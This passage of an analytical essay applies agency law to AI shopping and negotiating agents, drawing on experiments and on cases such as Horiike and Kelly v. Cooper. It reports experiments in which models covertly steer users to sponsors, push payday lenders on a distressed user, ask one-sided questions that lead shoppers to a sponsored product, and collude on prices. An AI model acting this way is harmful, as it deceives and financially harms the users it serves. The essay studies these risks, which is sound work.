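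The title overstates the table's effect, because the request also told the model how to choose. The instruction to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule alone cut the rate to 2.4% for the ten models. The table also worked because both flights were already in the model's input. In the $450 purchase, a platform could defeat the request by searching only its partners' shops. The user also has to make the request, whereas a principal should not have to ask a legal agent for loyalty.

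The replication also casts doubt on the exact figures for hidden sponsorship. Both teams used a language model to grade the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same 1,000 replies, one flagged hidden sponsorship in 5% of them and the others in 33% and 34%. The effect of the table request was nearly the same with each grader.

Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did so, but the nine other models did in at least 60% of trials. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the ten others did in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that only safety training can help, because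 someone in distress is in no position to compare offers. They did not try the table request on loans, so this claim is untested.

### What platforms actually do

A platform could fairly object that these models only followed instructions, and that nobody has shown that real platforms give such instructions. Wu and colleagues reply that their prompt left the choice to the model, so the results show each model's default behaviour. The large differences between models support this reply. But the platform would be right that the experiments measure what a platform could get a model to do, and how little pressure it would need, rather than what real platforms do. The objection would be a weak legal defence for a platform that does write such a prompt, since any duty of loyalty would fall on the platform rather than the model.

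A small test of a newer model gives some reassurance. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) had GPT-6 Sol ask a simulated shopper one question about their preferences. A separate recommender, which did not know who the sponsor was, then chose between two products. Telling the questioning model that the platform would benefit from the sale of one product, but that it should remain helpful, did not change the choice in any of 40 cases. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 70% of cases, up from 40%. Twelve of the 40 simulated shoppers ended up worse off and none better off. The test does not show that newer models would recommend the cheaper flight, because it did not repeat the flight experiment.

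The major platforms say that they keep advertising apart from their assistants' answers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the companies' official statements as of May 2026:

- ChatGPT shows labelled ads below its answers to some users on its free and cheapest plans, and OpenAI says that they do not influence the answers.
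- Microsoft Copilot also puts ads below the answer and explains how they relate to the conversation.
- Google places ads above, below and in some countries within its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results.
- Perplexity sells products through its assistant but says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.
- Anthropic says that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers will not influence its responses.

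Most of this information comes from the companies themselves, although an audit of ChatGPT that Pouryousef and colleagues cite also found that the ads were separate from the answers. If the companies' accounts are accurate, these ads differ from the $450 purchase because the assistant gives the same advice regardless of who pays. The ads could still conflict with a legal agent's duty of confidentiality, because Copilot uses the whole conversation to choose them and ChatGPT may draw on past chats.

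Advertising can also get into an answer without the platform's involvement. Assistants often call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. But of the 6,499 ads they collected, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. The model receives any label as ordinary text and may leave it out of the answer. A platform that earns nothing from these ads has no conflict of interest, though passing them on unchecked may be careless.

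### Would users be giving informed consent?

Suppose the platform in the $450 purchase includes this sentence in its terms of service: "We may earn a commission when you buy through our assistant." The sentence would probably not meet the conditions of section 8.06. It discloses that the platform may receive money, but not that the money affects which seller the assistant chooses or that the user may pay more as a result. It also covers every kind of purchase, so it is close to the open-ended consent that has no effect.

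A "Sponsored" label beside the $450 offer is better because it concerns a specific purchase. It might largely satisfy advertising law. Pouryousef and colleagues explain that the European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires each ad to come with a label, the advertiser's name and the reason for showing it to that user. None of this includes the $425 offer, the fact most likely to change the user's mind.

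To disclose fully, the assistant would have to tell the user, "This seller pays us $18. Another seller has the same item for $425. Do you want to buy it for $450?" A user who agreed would be giving informed consent, but hardly anyone would agree. The platform can therefore get valid consent to this overcharge only by giving the user an easy way to avoid it.

Consent to a type of purchase is more realistic. When users sign up, the platform might explain that the assistant is free because sellers pay commissions, that it will choose a paying seller for household goods even when another is up to $30 cheaper, and that for $5 a month it will always choose the cheapest. This notice describes the type of transaction, the platform's interest and the likely cost, and it lets the user refuse. A court could reasonably uphold the user's consent if the platform kept to those limits and otherwise dealt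 fairly. If the platform also represented the sellers, it would need their informed consent too, including permission to tell users that cheaper offers exist.

Such a notice would not cover less direct influence, such as the one-sided questions in Li's experiment. A language model that reviewed 20 of those conversations judged every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. The platform would have to disclose both who paid it and how it chose the questions.

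### The case for more than disclosure

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. Users of an AI agent may also never see the options that it rejected, and may have let it accept a website's terms on their behalf. The brief therefore proposes at least four obligations for the companies that develop and run AI agents:

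- They should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
- They must ensure that the agent does not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
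- They should obtain the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions or in sensitive areas such as financial services.

The rule against steering matters most for the $450 purchase, because neither disclosing the commission nor asking the user to approve the price would reveal the cheaper offer. But because of the word "materially", it is debatable whether the rule covers a $25 overcharge, which is under 6% of the price. Agency law is stricter, since a legal agent can forfeit a secret commission even without causing any loss.

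The best argument against a strict ban on steering is that disclosure can work well when it is specific. Hawaii's house sellers, for example, lost far less to dual agency after the state required written disclosure. A ban could also deprive people of free assistants that they would knowingly accept. Qiu and Mei point out that commercial suggestions can help users by pointing them to relevant products. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, an Open Markets Institute report, Sally Hubbard also leaves room for disclosure. She calls on policymakers to ensure either that AI agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation.

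Disclosure may also be more useful in software than on paper. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard record to each paid item in a tool's results, listing the advertiser, why the item was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The app could then show the record to the user regardless of what the model wrote. An AI agent could read thousands of these records, and the experiments with "Sponsored" labels suggest that it might rank the paid items lower.

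This reply is weaker when the conflicted platform also controls the AI agent that reads the records, since Wadi and Ma found that agents avoid sponsored items less when told they work for the platform. The comparison with Hawaii is also limited, because a house seller reads one disclosure before one of the largest transactions of their life, while someone who uses an assistant for everyday shopping might see several a week, each for a purchase of a few dollars.

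## What changes when one provider's AI agents represent both buyer and seller?

A provider whose AI agents bargain for both the buyer and the seller may have two clients with opposed interests, which is dual agency in the strict sense. This differs from a platform that steers shoppers towards a sponsor, which is usually serving itself. Kolt says companies building AI agents will need to consider the two-client case, but does not resolve it. Real-estate brokerages have faced a similar situation for decades, because two salespeople from one firm can end up on opposite sides of a sale.

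### Two salespeople from one brokerage

In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker*, the seller of a house in Malibu and the buyer, Hiroshi Horiike, worked with salespeople from different offices of the same brokerage. The seller's salesperson, Chris Cortazzo, advertised the house as having about 15,000 square feet of living areas. The building permit listed a house of 9,224 square feet, plus a guest house, a garage and a basement of unspecified size. Cortazzo had advised an earlier couple in writing to have a specialist check the area. Horiike received the permit and a standard advisory form, but no such note. He noticed the discrepancy in 2009, after buying the house, and sued.

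Coldwell Banker accepted that it was a dual agent, and Horiike had signed the consent forms, but Cortazzo claimed to represent only the seller. The California Supreme Court held that he owed Horiike the same duty as the firm did, which was to learn and disclose all facts that materially affected the property's value or desirability. Under state law a salesperson can act only on behalf of a broker, so Cortazzo had no relationship with the seller separate from the firm's. The law also presumes that a brokerage knows whatever its salespeople know, and the firm could disclose what Cortazzo alone knew only through him. The court did not decide whether he had breached the duty.

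The ruling is narrow because correcting the floor area would not have revealed any of the seller's secrets. The brokerage objected that clients would lose a salesperson's undivided loyalty. The court replied that such concerns are "inherent in dual agency, whether at the salesperson or the broker level", and that the legislature could separate the salespeople's duties, as Alaska, Connecticut and Illinois had.

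Illinois allows one brokerage to serve both buyer and seller through designated agency. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Brokerage agreements; designated agency*, a brokerage names the only salespeople at the firm who will represent a client. If different salespeople represent the buyer and the seller, the brokerage does not legally count as acting for both. The firm must take "ordinary and necessary care" to protect what clients tell their salespeople. A salesperson who personally represents both sides, however, needs the informed written consent of all clients under the General Assembly's *Dual agency*.

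An AI provider could not use this solution without a new statute. The Illinois rules apply only to real estate, where they replace the common law of agency, as the text on FindLaw states. They also depend on two people who can each owe loyalty to one client. Two AI agents are both tools, so if the provider is a legal agent at all, there is nobody else to designate. Its legal position is closer to that of a single broker acting for both sides, even if its two AI agents are better separated than two colleagues would be.

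### Clients who know that the agent has other clients

A provider might reply that everyone knows it serves millions of people, some of whom will want opposite things. The Privy Council's *Kelly v. Cooper* (1993), an appeal from Bermuda, gives this some support. Horace Kelly and a neighbour had hired the same estate agents to sell their adjacent houses. The American businessman Ross Perot agreed to buy the neighbour's house for $2 million and offered $2.5 million for Kelly's. The agents did not tell Kelly about the other purchase, although a buyer who wants both houses may pay extra for the second. Kelly accepted the offer, later learned of the other purchase and refused to pay the $125,000 commission.

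The Privy Council ruled for the estate agents. It agreed that the information was material, but reasoned that estate agents cannot do their job unless they can act for rival sellers. Because Kelly knew this when he hired them, his contract contained an implied term that they could act for his competitors and keep each client's secrets.

This reasoning would help a provider whose AI agents represent two people trying to buy the same flat, but it would help much less if they represent the buyer and the seller. The Privy Council distinguished an earlier case, *North and South Trust Co. v. Berkeley*, in which insurance brokers acting for a policyholder also took instructions from the insurers handling the claim. Nothing in that relationship implied a right to act for the opposing party.

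### What two AI agents may share

Two AI agents from one provider have the same company behind them, and they may also have the same model, the same stored data and a fee that depends on closing the deal. Not all of these features create a conflict like the brokerage's.

Using the same model for buyer and seller does not in itself create a conflict, because two copies with separate instructions have no access to each other's secrets. They are much like two brokers who learned to negotiate from the same textbook, and their shared habits can still affect the price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude models traded people's belongings, one AI agent asked $75 for a folding bike, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. If both agents tend to split the difference, the side that opens with the more extreme figure gains.

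If a company agrees to represent both buyer and seller through its AI agents, it has the same conflict of interest as a brokerage that represents both sides. It owes loyalty to each user, no matter how many copies of the model it runs. It also influences how hard each copy bargains, through training and standing instructions.

Stored data creates a conflict if one side's secrets can reach the other. In the earlier house sale, a provider that had saved both clients' price limits would hold the same secrets as the shared broker. California law presumes that a brokerage knows what its salespeople know, but it is unclear whether a court would presume that a company knows everything on its servers. A provider that keeps the two clients' files apart, and prevents its staff and other software from combining them, has a good argument that it does not know what the files contain.

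If the provider earns a fee only when a deal closes, it has the same reason as a broker to prefer any deal to none. A flat subscription avoids this incentive. Charging by the amount of text processed could create the opposite bias, because the provider would earn more the longer its two AI agents haggled.

The provider's best defence is that it resembles a telephone company. Nobody thinks a telephone company represents either party when two of its customers negotiate by phone. The comparison works well for a provider that only sells access to its model to two unrelated platforms, keeps their data apart and has no stake in the deal. It works less well for a provider that offers both users an assistant to bargain for them. Unlike a telephone company, the assistant decides what its user offers, and the user has delegated that decision in the hope of getting a better price.

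### A market run entirely by Claude

Project Deal ran for one week in December 2025 with 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their AI agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

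Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four markets and found that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. Anthropic notes that these estimates may be too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

The raw averages suggest a larger gap but are weaker evidence. Opus sold to Haiku for $24.18 on average and to another Opus for $18.63. These averages cover different items, so Haiku's users would have paid more on average if they happened to buy more snowboards and fewer ping-pong balls, however well Haiku bargained.

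The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Users could not make up the difference by asking for tougher bargaining, since such instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of aggressive sellers.

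Project Deal did not test whether sharing a provider harms anyone. Claude represented both sides of every deal, so there was no market with two providers for comparison, and a buyer with a weak model might do just as badly against a strong one from another company. But the results do show that a provider on both sides has to choose how capable an agent each side gets and whether to tell them. A brokerage that gave the seller its best negotiator and the buyer a trainee, and told neither, would struggle to show that it had dealt fairly with the buyer. Charging less for the weaker model only partly solves this problem. Buyers who choose a cheaper plan expect a less capable assistant, but they may not expect the same company to have sold the seller a better one to use against them.

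Giving both sides the same model would close this gap. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats two equally capable AI agents as the fair baseline. In its experiments, nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, bargained with one another over real products, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. But the duty of loyalty does not require an even match. A buyer is free to hire a better negotiator than the seller has, and a provider that holds back its best model to keep the match even is not acting wholly for that buyer.

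### Secrets that leak through conversation

Keeping the two users' files apart does not stop an AI agent from revealing how much its user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had one AI agent shop for headphones and another sell them. In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's AI agent had one of six secret budgets between $50 and $500. In the other half, it had only a description of its user, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile, that the researchers wrote to suggest one of those six amounts. A third AI agent then read the conversation and estimated the most that the buyer would pay.

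With the descriptions, the estimates rose by about $1.00 for every extra dollar the buyer was meant to be willing to pay, compared with only $0.21 with the secret budgets. The information leaked mostly through how the AI agents shopped. The student's agent asked whether going from $50 to $90 was worth it, while the audiophile's asked about lossless sound. When Alavi and Nozari removed everything that identified the buyer from the transcripts, the estimates still rose by $0.93 per dollar.

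The experiment measured how much a seller could infer about the buyer, but it did not test how the seller would set prices. The shop's prices were fixed, apart from a discount of up to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also played every role, so the experiment cannot show whether a model infers more from a copy of itself than from a rival's model. The same information might leak between agents from different providers.

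If a buyer's AI agent gives away the most the buyer would pay, the legal question is harder when the same provider also built the seller's agent. A seller's broker who guesses a buyer's limit from what the buyer says is doing the job well and hasn't misused confidential information. But here the provider built both the agent that reveals the limit and the agent that can detect it, and fixing the leak would help the provider's buyers but hurt its sellers.

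Users can partly protect themselves by giving their agent a confidential price limit instead of personal details. But even the limit can work against them. Zhu and colleagues found that AI agents with generous budgets settled more readily, despite instructions to get the lowest price.

### Different providers, or one agent for everyone

If sharing a provider is the problem, one remedy is to require the buyer and seller to use different ones. There is little evidence on whether this would work, but *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers who all used the same model with sellers who used models from different providers. In its simulated metals market, five sellers with costs of $80 a lot faced five buyers who valued a lot at $100. The competitive price was $90, and the sellers could message one another. The average trade price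 was $91.44 when all the sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when they all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $89.37 when three used GPT-4.1 and two used Claude. Buyers therefore paid less with the mix than with GPT-4.1 alone but more than with Claude alone, though these differences are within the margin of error.

Instructions mattered far more. A message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers that did not keep their margins up raised the average price to $96.26, while a warning that a regulator was monitoring their messages lowered it to $86.24. The experiment concerns sellers colluding against buyers, which is a matter for competition law, but it suggests that the instructions a provider or user gives an AI agent can matter more than whether its counterparts run on the same model.

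Other research points instead towards having a single AI agent serve everyone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one AI agent acting for a whole group with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The groups shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a queue for software changes, or had to make a joint order or booking. The single AI agent did better in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, for example, it achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, against 30% for the team. The separate AI agents often failed to act in large groups, or placed a joint order before reading one another's messages.

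This supports a common agent only where the users' main problem is coordination. In the house sale, a single AI agent that knew both limits would never let the deal collapse because the seller held out too long, and it might find a moving date that suited both families. But the price only affects how the two clients split the $40,000 between their limits, and a measure of group success can't be used to decide who should get it. The single agent also did well partly by ranking users' jobs by value and leaving the less valuable ones undone. A legal agent would need consent to sacrifice one client for another in this way.

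Separate agents can also coordinate. Paliskara and colleagues found that better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate AI agents at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's rate was 84.3%. Users may therefore be able to keep their own representatives without losing the benefits of cooperation.

### Safeguards

Agency law suggests several precautions for a provider that wants to serve both sides. The most basic is to separate the two sides' data, so that neither AI agent can retrieve what the other's user has said. Illinois requires this of brokerages, although it lets salespeople discuss a client's confidential information with the firm to get advice. A provider could be stricter and bar its staff from reading either side's file during a negotiation. Separating the data doesn't stop a user's limits from leaking through the conversation, and the provider still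 controls how both AI agents behave.

Consent must come from both users. In *Kelly v. Cooper*, the agents could have told Kelly about Perot's other purchase only if the neighbour had agreed as well. Two AI agents could begin by identifying their providers and, if they share one, pause to ask each user whether to continue. The request would have to explain what information the provider will withhold from each side and how it gets paid. Asking each time would be reasonable for a house or a car but tiresome for a $12 purchase, where users would probably want to consent in advance to a defined type of deal. If most sellers use the same provider, a buyer who refuses may have to find another assistant or bargain alone.

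The provider should also disclose which model represents each side. After Project Deal, it is hard to deny that this would affect a user's judgment. A model's name means little to most people, so a useful notice would estimate the difference in money, for example by stating that buyers with the basic model tend to pay about $2 more for a $12 item. The seller may object to revealing their model, in which case the provider also needs their consent to disclose it. Disclosure also does not help a buyer who cannot afford the better model.

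Charging a flat fee would remove the provider's interest in closing the deal, but the provider would still want to keep its more valuable customer happy. A retailer that pays for a million negotiations a year matters more to the provider than a shopper with a $20 subscription. That difference could influence how the company trains and tests both AI agents, even if neither agent's instructions mention it.

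Outside testing could help detect such favouritism. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five of a legal agent's duties into checks on a record of the negotiation, including whether the AI agent revealed its user's limit or exceeded its authority. Its loyalty check tests only whether the AI agent accepted terms worse than the user's limit, and it reports separately how much better than that limit the user did. An AI agent that paid the house buyer's full limit of $520,000 would pass the loyalty check, even though the seller would get the whole $40,000. A tester would have to compare the prices a provider's AI agents obtain when they negotiate against each other with the prices they obtain against another company's agents to find out whether the provider favours one side.
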